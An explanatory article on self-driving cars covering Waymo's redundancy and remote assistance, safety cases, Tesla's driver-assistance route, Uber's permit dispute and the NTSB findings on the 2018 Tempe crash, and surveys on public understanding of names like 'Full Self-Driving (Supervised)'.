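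The onboard software combines the sensor data into a picture of the objects around the car, predicts how they will move and proposes a path. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* also describes a slower model, trained using Google's Gemini, for scenes that need more interpretation. For example, if a vehicle is on fire beside an open lane, this model can prompt the car to turn round even though there may be enough room to pass.

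A separate onboard layer then checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any path that risks a collision. Waymo calls this layer independent, but it may be only partly so, because the model that generates the paths also supplies signals for checking them. If the layer relies on the model's view of the road, it can't detect a pedestrian the model missed. The 2020 cars also had separate collision-avoidance systems that monitored the road immediately ahead and behind and braked if the main system missed something.

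### Two of everything that matters

Those cars, converted Chrysler minivans, also had a second braking system, two independent controllers for the steering motor, two power sources and duplicate wiring for control commands. A second computer ran constantly in the background, ready to stop the car if the first one failed. In the current design, according to Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026), the computer consists of two "independent engines" that normally share the work, and if one develops a fault, the other takes over.

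A backup helps most when it and the main system fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose each of two braking systems fails on one trip in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both will fail on one trip in 100 million. But if 1% of failures have a cause that disables both, such as a shared software error, the rate rises to about one trip in a million. This is a good reason to combine cameras with lidar and radar instead of fitting more cameras.

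### From a dirty lens to a safe stop

Suppose that during the Tuesday robotaxi trip, a lorry throws dirty water over one of the car's forward cameras. One of the thousands of fault checks the system runs every second detects that the picture has deteriorated, and a built-in cleaner tries to clear the lens. Meanwhile, lidar and radar make up for the camera's limited view, as Waymo (2026) explained when announcing its sixth-generation system. They can still measure the distance to the van ahead, but they can't detect the colour of a traffic light.

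If the lens stays dirty, the system must either continue or stop, and Waymo says which it does depends on the type of road, the traffic and how much has failed. The car may pull over or, if it can't, stop where it is. A support employee then contacts the passenger, and staff collect the car if it can't continue. They help only after the car has stopped, because a Level 4 system has to be able to stop by itself.

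A car that has stopped safely may still be blocking the road. On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm this first and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that this worked for several hours, but that at about 5 pm the requests began to arrive much faster than usual. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

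Between noon and 11 pm, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to move the rest. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. But the episode exposed a weakness that duplicate hardware cannot fix. It is sensible for a car to ask for confirmation when one signal is out, but when hundreds fail, many cars need the same few employees at once. Waymo has since added an alert for surges in these requests, and can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer.

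### Remote help and remote driving

In remote driving, a person outside the car steers and brakes it, whereas in remote assistance that person only gives information or advice and the car's own system does the driving. For example, if cones block a street, a Waymo car can send a request to an employee, who looks at the camera views and suggests a way round. The system can then follow the suggestion, delay it or reject it. In one case shown in a Waymo video, the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter the suggested path.

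The distinction between remote driving and remote assistance matters because video and commands take time to travel. Waymo says the typical one-way delay for its overseas staff is 250 milliseconds. Someone driving the car from there would see the road a quarter of a second late, and each command would take another quarter of a second to arrive. At 65 mph, the car travels about 14.5 metres in that half-second, not counting the person's reaction time. With remote assistance, the car can still brake for a pedestrian while it waits for advice.

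Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about their remote staff in February 2026. Interiano (2026) explained in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that one of Aurora's driverless lorries will perform a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers it. Other companies described similar arrangements in their letters, but Tesla allows its remote staff to do more.

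| Company | What remote staff normally do | Can they move the vehicle directly? | Where they work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | No remote driving; a tool can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, unused outside training as of February | US and Philippines |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path and order short low-speed movements | Yes, as a last resort, from a standstill and at up to 10 mph | US |
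| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest paths | No | US |
| Aurora (lorries) | Give information and advice | No | US |

The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide use remote operators who can drive the vehicles.

#### Are people secretly driving the cars?

After Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate hearing that some of its remote staff were in the Philippines, Audacy's *Waymo confirms overseas remote drivers support robotaxis in rare situations* reported that the cars could "hand control to remote human drivers". Waymo denies this, and its staffing figures support the denial. Waymo (2026) reported having about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove more than 4 million miles a week. If the cars averaged 20 mph, nearly 1,200 of them would have been moving at a typical moment, or about 17 for every agent,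 which is too many for one person to drive at once.

Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 106 seconds for each of the 400,000 rides. The time spent helping cars must be lower, since agents are sometimes idle and also do jobs such as checking whether a car is clean. But the total would be enough for several short interventions on every trip, so these figures cannot show that the cars rarely need advice.

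The companies could settle the question by publishing how often their remote agents give advice. All seven refused, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). In its letter, Waymo called its figures trade secrets and argued that the raw number of requests would reveal little, because the car resolves the vast majority by itself before an agent answers. This is a fair objection to counting requests, but a poor reason to withhold the number of times advice changed what a car did, which Markey also requested. Tesla gave the locations of its two remote centres but did not say how many people worked there.

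Waymo commissioned an audit of its remote assistance programme from TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, which visited one site and confirmed that the programme followed an industry consortium's best-practice standard (Waymo, 2025). This is some evidence that remote staff advise the cars rather than drive them, though the companies helped write the standard.

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) objects to the distinction itself. He argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers and that what matters is whether the car and its remote helper are acceptably safe together. SAE's definitions partly support him, because they count recognising what is on the road as part of driving. A person who tells the car that the way is clear may therefore be doing a small part of the driving task without operating the brakes.

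Waymo's remote agents don't drive its cars in the ordinary sense, but their mistakes can still cause a car to do something dangerous. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote agent had given the car incorrect information. The companies had assured Markey that their systems would reject dangerous advice, but this car accepted it.

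### Deciding that the human can go

To remove the human driver, a company starts with a limited operational design domain, such as part of one city in good weather, and works to show that the system can handle it. Waymo's software will not plan a route outside the approved area, and it stops the car safely if conditions such as a sudden snowstorm make driving unsafe. The company then widens the domain in steps. In a letter to its California regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that in November 2025 the state had approved an expansion that included San Diego. Public service there opened ten months later.

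The driving software gets much of its practice in simulation. Waymo's 2020 report gives the example of a flashing yellow arrow at a junction in Mesa, Arizona, where a car turning left has to find a gap in oncoming traffic. Engineers built a virtual copy of the junction and varied the speed of the other cars, the timing of the lights and the number of pedestrians, which turned one encounter into thousands. The other traffic must respond to what the simulated car does. If the simulator only replays a recording and the simulated car brakes early, the car behind may drive straight through it, when a real driver would have slowed down. A simulator can still misrepresent how people behave, and Waymo accepts that no amount of simulation replaces driverless miles.

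Each new version of the software then goes to a few cars, usually starting with experienced drivers on a private test track, where engineers can stage a near-collision without endangering the public. If the software works as intended, Waymo introduces it to cars on public roads, at first to a small number of them.

#### The safety case

Engineers use a safety case to decide whether the evidence from all this testing is enough. A safety case is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in particular conditions. It has three parts: a goal, an argument that breaks the goal into smaller claims, and evidence for each claim. The method is older than self-driving cars, and *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) traces it to defence and railway rules.

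In the dirty camera example, the claim might be that losing one forward camera will not cause a collision. To support it, the company would have to show that the car detects the loss in time, that the other sensors still find everything it could hit, and that it can reach a safe stop on every kind of road in its domain. Test-track results might support the first point and simulation the second. The structure is useful because it makes missing evidence obvious. For example, if nobody has tested the stop on a bridge with no shoulder, the claim is unproven unless the company removes such bridges from the domain.

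Waymo's overall goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk", so some risk remains, which the company judges acceptable. It uses twelve criteria for this judgement and acknowledges that the industry has no agreed method (Waymo, 2025). According to slides by Victor (2021), staff from across the company compare a new version's performance with targets they set in advance. They then make a recommendation to Waymo's Safety Board, which makes the final decision on releasing it to the fleet.

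A well-organised safety case can still be wrong. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that the most common method of drawing one up shows how the argument fits together but gives little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough. TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo's safety case programme examined how the company makes and manages its claims, which is different from an outside finding that the cars are safe. Unless the law gives somebody else a say, the company that profits from removing the driver also chooses the safety criteria and judges whether it has met them.

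The case also has to change when the cars do something unexpected. Between September and November 2025, Waymo received 12 citations for passing stopped school buses, though none of the incidents involved a collision. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that the Safety Board met on December 2 to review the problem, including how often human drivers do the same thing, and decided on a recall. By then, monitoring had already led Waymo to update the software in every affected car, but only after the cars had repeatedly broken a rule that protects children.

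### Can driver assistance grow into a robotaxi?

Waymo built its system for driverless operation, while Tesla is trying to get there from driver assistance. In an August 2026 post, Waymo called that route a "false summit", a peak that looks like the top of the mountain until the climber reaches it. Waymo named no competitor, but Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, points out that Tesla is taking this route with FSD.

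Tesla's first argument is about data. Its customers drive in far more places than any robotaxi fleet, and Tesla trains its software on what their cars record. If a dangerous situation arises once in 10 million miles, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's did in February, would meet it about every two and a half weeks. A customer fleet driving 100 million miles a week would meet it ten times a week. The owners also pay for the cars and supervise them, so Tesla can collect this data without employing a driver for each car.

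The second part of the case is cost. Tesla does without lidar and relies on cameras, which are cheap enough to fit to every car it sells. Musk has also argued that more sensors can make a car less safe because their readings may conflict. eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides* quotes him calling this problem "sensor contention". If cameras are enough, and the software can drive without a detailed map, Tesla could start service in a new city without first surveying it or building a special fleet.

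Tesla wants to use one software base for both its supervised driver-assistance system and its robotaxis. A correction made for owners' cars could then also improve the taxis, and sales of the supervised system help pay for the driverless one. Tesla favours an "end-to-end" system, a neural network that takes in sensor data and directly outputs steering commands. Supporters expect such a network to handle situations that engineers wrote no rules for. If they are right, Waymo's work on maps and extra sensors will become an unnecessary expense.

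Waymo replies that the hardest problems don't show up in supervised miles. When a driver takes over, the company learns that a person was worried, but not how the trip would have ended otherwise. It can try to work that out in simulation, though simulation has limits. A supervised car also never has to find its own way to a safe stop or wait in a junction for an answer, because the driver handles those situations. Data from customers can therefore teach a system a great deal about driving but much less about fallback.

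Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, told Axios that the company had tried end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety standard at its scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*). Axios notes that Waymo has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with a long head start.

The evidence from 2026 rules out the most extreme version of each position. Tesla has carried passengers without an employee on board, so driverless operation can be reached from driver assistance, though Tesla's unsupervised mileage is still small for judging rare, severe crashes. Waymo has a much longer driverless record and reports far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have. But The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that Waymo's cars keep encountering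 situations their software isn't prepared to handle, so a purpose-built system evidently still needs a lot of work too.

The San Francisco power cut exposed a weakness in Waymo's service, but it also supports the company's argument. Human supervisors would have driven through the dark junctions, and Waymo might never have discovered that its cars could overwhelm the people who advise them. Tesla can expect to find problems of its own as its driverless service grows, however many supervised miles it has driven.

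Waymo's and Tesla's approaches have moved closer together in hardware and software. Waymo's fifth-generation cars had 29 cameras, while its latest system has 13, and Waymo says the price of lidar has fallen sharply over five years. That weakens Tesla's argument about cost, though it does not show that lidar is necessary. Waymo has also replaced many of its specialised programs with a few large models, which brings it closer to Tesla's approach. Tesla has had to add remote staff, who have more direct control over its cars than Waymo's remote staff have over theirs.

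How much of a supervised system can carry over to a robotaxi remains in dispute. The part that recognises a cyclist and steers around her can plausibly serve both products. The fallback cannot carry over, because in a Level 2 car the fallback is the driver. A software update could turn an owner's Model Y into a robotaxi only if the car already had the sensors and the backup braking, steering and computing it would need with nobody at the wheel.

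## Test vehicles with a human on board

A company developing a robotaxi usually tests it on public roads with a safety driver, a trained employee who sits at the wheel and takes over if the automated system makes a mistake. The system is Level 4 by design, but during the tests the fallback is a person, as in a Level 2 car, and the work of supervising is much the same.

A safety driver is in the test vehicle only to supervise it, whereas an owner using driver assistance is also trying to get somewhere. The safety driver's employer sets the route, the hours and the training, and can put a second employee in the car. The software is also unfinished, so the company has to plan for mistakes.

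People have placed Uber's test cars at three different levels. Uber compared them to Tesla's Autopilot, which is Level 2. A law journal article, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, puts the car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, at Level 3. In its final report on that crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB described the system as intended to be Level 4. The NTSB's classification fits SAE's approach best, because SAE's levels are based on the developer's design.

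### Uber's case for testing without a permit

California adopted rules for testing autonomous vehicles in 2014. Companies needed a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, and to get one they had to train their test drivers and have a $5 million insurance policy or bond. Permit holders then had to report crashes and times when a driver took over from the system. By December 2016, 20 companies held permits, covering 130 vehicles and more than 480 test drivers.

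Uber did not hold a California permit to test autonomous vehicles (AVs). In September 2016 Brian Soublet, a lawyer at the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), saw an online video of what looked like a self-driving Uber in San Francisco and asked whether the car had been driving itself. Anthony Levandowski, who ran Uber's self-driving programme, replied that a person had been driving and that the hardware on the car was "cool safety equipment", according to The Drive's *Emails Show Uber Argued With CA DMV for Months*. Gizmodo Australia quotes another email in which he told the DMV that getting a permit "reinforces the misperception that we are an AV".

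On December 14, Uber opened the cars to customers in San Francisco, with a driver and an engineer in the front seats. The law covered technology that could drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". In *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*, Levandowski argued that Uber's cars could not do that because somebody had to monitor them at all times. He said they worked like Autopilot, which needed no permit, and that with trained operators watching they were "no different than any other car on the road today".

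Witnesses soon recorded Uber's Volvos failing to stop at red lights. Thanawala (2016) reported in *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads* that Uber said one such incident, outside the city's Museum of Modern Art, illustrated why the cars needed constant monitoring and so did not need a permit. The company also blamed human error. According to The Drive, internal documents seen by the New York Times showed that the cars were driving themselves when they ran six red lights.

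On the day of the launch, the DMV told Uber in a letter from Soublet that the service was illegal without a permit (reprinted in full in Quartz's *California’s DMV says Uber “must cease” operating its self-driving cars*, 2016). Two days later, the state attorney general's office threatened to seek a court order, in a letter by Neri and Tigno (in *'Department of Motor Vehicles' Communication to Uber*, 2016). On December 21, the DMV moved to revoke the registrations of 16 cars because Uber had not properly marked them as test vehicles. It also offered a permit that could be issued in less than 72 hours, according to its press release in Etopia News' *California DMV revokes Uber’s driverless cars’ registrations* (2016). Uber declined and sent the cars to Arizona. The following March, it said it would apply for a permit after all, as Fortune's *Uber Wants a Permit to Restart Its Self-Driving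 Car Pilot in California* (2017) reported.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, thought the DMV was right but admitted that the law was badly drafted. It defined autonomous technology as something that can drive without monitoring, yet required a human to monitor it during tests. In *Uber must follow California's laws*, Smith called Uber's reading "textually plausible but contextually untenable". Companies test such a system because it cannot yet drive reliably alone, so under Uber's reading, the testing rules would not have applied to any test vehicle.

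Uber's comparison with Autopilot was fair in one respect, because the safety of both depended on a person noticing the system's mistakes. But that is a better argument for stricter rules on Autopilot than for exempting Uber. Smith distinguished the two partly by their purpose, since Uber's cars were on the road to develop the technology and Tesla's were there to take their owners somewhere. He also pointed out that Uber called its cars self-driving and Tesla did not. That second distinction no longer holds, because Tesla now sells a supervised product called Full Self-Driving.

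### Tempe, March 18, 2018

Arizona required much less of Uber. Under a 2015 executive order, a company could test without applying to anyone, as long as somebody inside or outside the vehicle could direct its movement if necessary. By March 2018, Uber's centre in Tempe had 40 Volvo XC90s and 254 safety drivers, whom Uber called "vehicle operators".

At 9:58 on a Sunday evening, one of these cars was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane of North Mill Avenue. Its system had been driving for about 19 minutes, and the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, at a place with no crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data.

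| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detected her for the first time, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Assumed she was stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Assumed she was stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Expected her to travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Alternated between the same two predictions |
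| 2.6 | Bicycle | Assumed she was stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Expected her to travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Placed her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised an emergency, too late to steer around her, and held off braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually |

Vasquez had looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. The car had lost a little speed, mostly because it was slowing for a right turn at the next junction, not for Herzberg.

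#### The software

To predict where something is going, a system needs to know where it has been. A pedestrian's successive positions, for example, show that she is crossing the road. Uber's software in effect discarded an object's earlier positions each time it changed the object's classification. It then had to rely on what objects of the new type usually do, so it expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along the lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary.

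Uber's software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have initially assumed that she might cross there, because Uber had not included jaywalking among the goals it could assign to pedestrians. It could have predicted her path only after tracking her steadily as a pedestrian for long enough. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators, whom Uber trained to deal with jaywalkers, told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks.

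Uber added the one-second delay deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In an emergency, the software waited while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber expected the operator to take over during that second, but the car gave no alert until the second was over. The software would then brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it slowed the car gradually, even if braking harder would have reduced the force of the impact.

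Removing the delay would probably not have prevented the collision. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. The car would therefore have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its braking limit, and it had only 1.2 seconds left. The more serious failure came in the 4.4 seconds before that, when the sensors had detected Herzberg but the software kept misjudging where she was going.

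The Volvo's original emergency brake, which could detect pedestrians, might have done better. Uber disabled it whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of them, because the slower car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

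Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, which favours its own product. But when Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal before hitting it. The test car in Tempe lacked a working safety system that the same model had when it left the factory, although Levandowski had argued in 2016 that a supervised test car was no different from any other car.

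#### The operator and the missing colleague

Phone records showed that Vasquez's account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports a different account from her lawyers, who said that the programme was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at a work phone on her knee, which showed a messaging app for Uber employees.

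Either way, she was not watching the road. She told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", and Herzberg is visible in the car's video for only about 2 seconds, but the camera made the road look darker than it was. Four nights later, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time to prevent the crash.

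Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat at the wheel, and the other used a laptop to record anything unusual. Uber then installed a tablet that made the recording simpler, and gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. Cruise still used two people at that time, according to Fortune (2019). Uber's lone operator sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and there was no longer a colleague in the car who could help watch the road and would have noticed an operator watching television.

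#### The company

Every Uber test car had a camera facing the driver's seat, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others, so it knew about the problem before the crash. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

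Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing. The head of operations did that work alongside his other duties, without experience in safety management. This may explain why Uber switched off the Volvo's automatic braking, delayed its own system's braking and removed the second operator, all in the same programme. Each decision had a practical reason, but each made safety depend more on the remaining operator.

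The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Naming the operator's failure as the probable cause is defensible, since an attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash. But Uber relied on her as its main protection in an emergency, even though the car gave her no warning and the company hardly checked whether she was watching.

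Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but in 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer told the court that Uber shared the blame because, with one person in the car, a crash was "not a question of if but when", NHPR reported.

### What the crash can tell us

The crash is strong evidence that putting a person in the driver's seat is not enough to make a test vehicle safe. Vasquez had three weeks of training, she was being paid to watch, and a camera was recording her. Her lapse was extreme, but the NTSB called prolonged distraction a typical effect of supervising automation.

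When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, it put two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime if the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also kept the Volvo's emergency brake on, removed the delay, and changed the software to keep an object's past positions after reclassifying it. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. Pennsylvania's guidance, which officials said the Tempe crash had influenced, called for either a second operator or enhanced training for tests above 25 mph.

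The human part of the explanation also applies to consumer cars, since the NTSB had already found inattention and overreliance in two crashes involving Level 2 systems. The software part does not, because Uber's car was a prototype with its factory automatic braking switched off, and the owner of an ordinary XC90 would have had that braking. One death is not enough to calculate a crash rate, even for Uber's own fleet.

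The crash is even weaker evidence about robotaxis with nobody at the wheel. These cars have no human operator who might stop watching the road or who could correct the software's mistakes. Uber's emergency plan depended on a human response, so the company would have needed a different plan before removing Vasquez from the car. Judging whether Waymo or Tesla has designed such a plan well enough requires evidence from their own systems and records, not from a 2018 prototype.

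### Tesla's stages in Austin

Tesla's service also went through a supervised stage, with employees riding with customers from June 2025. It was therefore called a robotaxi service before it met the definition used here. The move to rides without employees was slow, as Bonk noted in August 2026.

By the autumn, Tesla was publishing mileage specifically for cars with no employee aboard. It reported 438,000 miles in Austin without a safety monitor for the week ending October 18, up 30% from the week before, according to Lambert. Its best week across all its markets was 558,000 miles.

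Tesla went further with the Cybercab, putting a small number into commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026. NHTSA opened an audit of their certification the same day. The regulator's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the cars have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. In a Model Y, Tesla can put a safety driver back at the wheel if it loses confidence in a new version of the software. In a Cybercab without attached controls, an employee could still ride along and perhaps stop the car, but could not drive it in the usual way. The lack of attached controls shows that Tesla no longer relies on a driver on board, but not that this decision is justified.

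### How to tell which stage a company has reached

An empty driver's seat doesn't prove that a car is running without human supervision, because an employee may be in the passenger seat with a way to stop it. A company can also carry paying customers while an employee supervises. The most useful question is what would happen if the person responsible for watching fell asleep.

| Stage | Who is on board | If that person fell asleep | Example |
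|---|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance | An owner at the wheel | Nobody would catch the system's mistakes | A private Model Y using FSD (Supervised) |
| Supervised testing | A safety driver at the wheel | The same, unless a colleague stepped in | Uber in Tempe, 2018 |
| Service with a monitor | Passengers and an employee | The car would lose whatever protection the employee provided | Tesla in Austin, June 2025 |
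| Driverless service | Passengers, or nobody | The driving would not change | Waymo |
| Driverless service in a car without controls | Passengers, or nobody | The driving would not change | Tesla's Cybercab, from September 2026 |

An outsider usually can't run that test, but permits can help. California has one permit for testing with an operator on board, another for testing without one, and a third for public deployment. By January 2019 it had approved 62 permits of the first kind, one of the second and none of the third, so a company's announcement that it was "testing self-driving cars in California" almost always meant that somebody was at the wheel. Permits are less helpful in states that don't require them. At the time of the Tempe crash, Arizona required no application for testing with an operator on board.

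The wording of a company's mileage figures can also indicate whether an employee was in the car. Waymo's "rider-only" miles and Tesla's weekly figure for Austin, which covers cars with no safety monitor aboard, both exclude miles driven with an employee in the car. The term "autonomous miles" can include them. Uber's Volvo was in autonomous mode with a safety driver at the wheel when it hit Herzberg.

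## What people believe these systems can do

Few car buyers read a company's permits and mileage figures, which can help to show whether somebody was watching the road. In March 2025 the polling company Ipsos asked 2,186 people in the UK whether they could buy a car that would drive itself and need no attention for at least part of a journey. A quarter said yes, 53% correctly said no and 22% did not know.

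*What Does It Mean?* (Moss, Behailu and Jordan, 2026) reported the results to the UK's Department for Transport, which was deciding which terms to reserve for vehicles that can legally drive themselves. Of the people who thought such cars were on sale, 53% named Tesla unprompted. Ipsos also found that 18% thought they could buy a car whose user would not be responsible for the driving.

Among people who had driven a car with at least one assistance feature, 34% wrongly thought self-driving cars were on sale, compared with 16% of those who had not. The comparison is too rough to show that using the technology misleads people. Ipsos's list of features included lane departure warnings and parking aids, so many of these drivers may never have used a Level 2 system. Young drivers were also more likely to have used a feature (73% of those aged 16 to 34, against 58% of all drivers), and 44% of people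 that age thought self-driving cars were on sale. Moss and colleagues compared groups by one trait at a time, so their figures can't separate the effect of experience from that of age.

### What the word "Supervised" changes

Ipsos then showed people the names of driving systems and asked how much attention a driver must pay with each one switched on. The first five names in this table belong to Level 2 products. The last row comes from a separate question about a car using ordinary cruise control on a motorway. In that question, Ipsos explained that cruise control holds a set speed.

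| Name | No attention | Some attention | Full attention | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Self-Driving | 12% | 32% | 33% | 23% |
| Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 4% | 39% | 36% | 21% |
| Autopilot | 7% | 35% | 35% | 23% |
| SuperCruise | 5% | 25% | 34% | 36% |
| BlueCruise | 4% | 23% | 27% | 47% |
| Ordinary cruise control | 1% | 25% | 62% | 11% |

Moss and colleagues counted only "full attention" as the correct answer for how much attention the driver must pay. By that standard, 44% of respondents were wrong about Full Self-Driving and the same share were wrong about Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The researchers concluded that adding "Supervised" does not necessarily make the driver's role clearer. But with the added word, the share giving the most dangerous answer, that the driver need pay no attention, fell from 12% to 4%. Most of that shift was to "some attention", which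 also counted as wrong.

The middle answer is weak evidence of a false belief. Its full wording is that the driver "needs to be ready to take over in some situations", which is true of any Level 2 system. A quarter of people chose it even for ordinary cruise control, which does not steer, and few of them can have thought that cruise control drives the car. Some of those who chose it for Tesla's product probably also knew that they had to watch the road and found the wording close enough.

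When Ipsos asked about specific activities, the added word reduced errors on all four:

| The driver can... | Full Self-Driving | Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
|---|---|---|
| take their hands off the wheel | 32% | 22% |
| watch television on a built-in screen | 18% | 13% |
| use a hand-held phone | 18% | 12% |
| sleep or drink alcohol | 8% | 5% |

These differences may be larger than the word "Supervised" would produce on its own. The same people answered about both names, and in the question about attention, "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" always came straight after "Full Self-Driving". People who see both names together may infer that the first system needs no supervision, but a buyer normally sees only one. Even with "Supervised" in the name, about one person in eight thought the driver could use a phone, and another 26% did not know.

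The vaguer names did not leave people better informed. Fewer people were wrong about BlueCruise than about Full Self-Driving, but fewer were right too, because nearly half did not know. For Autopilot, 35% thought that drivers could take their hands off the wheel, compared with 22% for Co-pilot. That comparison is unreliable because Ipsos asked what the driver "is allowed to" do with Autopilot but what the driver "can" do with Co-pilot.

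People had a better idea of who is legally responsible. For Full Self-Driving, 45% said the person in the driver's seat has full legal responsibility, while only 33% said this person must pay full attention. So at least 12% of the sample thought the driver would be fully responsible without saying that the driver had to pay full attention.

### The Confident but Mistaken

Moss and colleagues found that the people who felt best informed were often the most wrong. Of those who said they knew a great deal about self-driving cars, 59% gave a wrong answer about how much attention a driver must pay when using Full Self-Driving, compared with 25% of people who were not aware of such cars. Moss and colleagues call people who were sure but wrong "The Confident but Mistaken". They were more often men, people under 35, graduates, Londoners, people from minority ethnic groups and people in professional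 or managerial households. A second group, "The Unsure", tended to answer "don't know" and included more women, people over 55 and people without a driving licence.

Men were wrong more often than women partly because they were more willing to guess. On Full Self-Driving, 49% of men and 39% of women answered incorrectly, while 17% of men and 28% of women said they did not know. About the same share of each group, 34% of men and 33% of women, answered correctly. The difference in willingness to guess still matters for safety, since drivers who know they are unsure have a reason to check the manual or keep watching the road.

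The most striking figures also come from very few people. Only 3% of the sample, about 65 people, claimed to know a great deal, and 17% of those, about 11 people, thought a driver could sleep or drink alcohol with Autopilot on. Careless answers could explain some of this. A respondent who clicked "yes" or "true" throughout would be recorded as saying that they had driven with assistance features, that self-driving cars were on sale and that the driver may sleep.

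The pattern does hold in a much larger group. Of about 1,000 people who had driven with at least one assistance feature, 18% thought a driver could use a hand-held phone with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), compared with 4% of drivers who had never used such a feature. A campaign aimed only at people who have never used the technology would miss many of those who misunderstand it.

### What earlier American surveys found

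In 2018, seven years before the British survey, IIHS tested product names with a better method. Its researchers telephoned 2,005 American drivers. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) explains that each driver heard two of five Level 2 product names, chosen at random and given without the manufacturer, and then said which activities would be safe with the system on. *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (IIHS, 2019) reports that 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with 33% or less for Super Cruise, ProPILOT Assist, Traffic Jam Assist and Driving Assistant Plus. Six per cent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

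The names were assigned at random, so differences between the people cannot easily explain the result. Autopilot's fame might, because it had been in the news for several years and anyone who recognised the name would have answered with what they had heard about Tesla in mind. Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems designed for hands-free driving, so people who said its drivers should keep their hands on the wheel were being more cautious than GM required.

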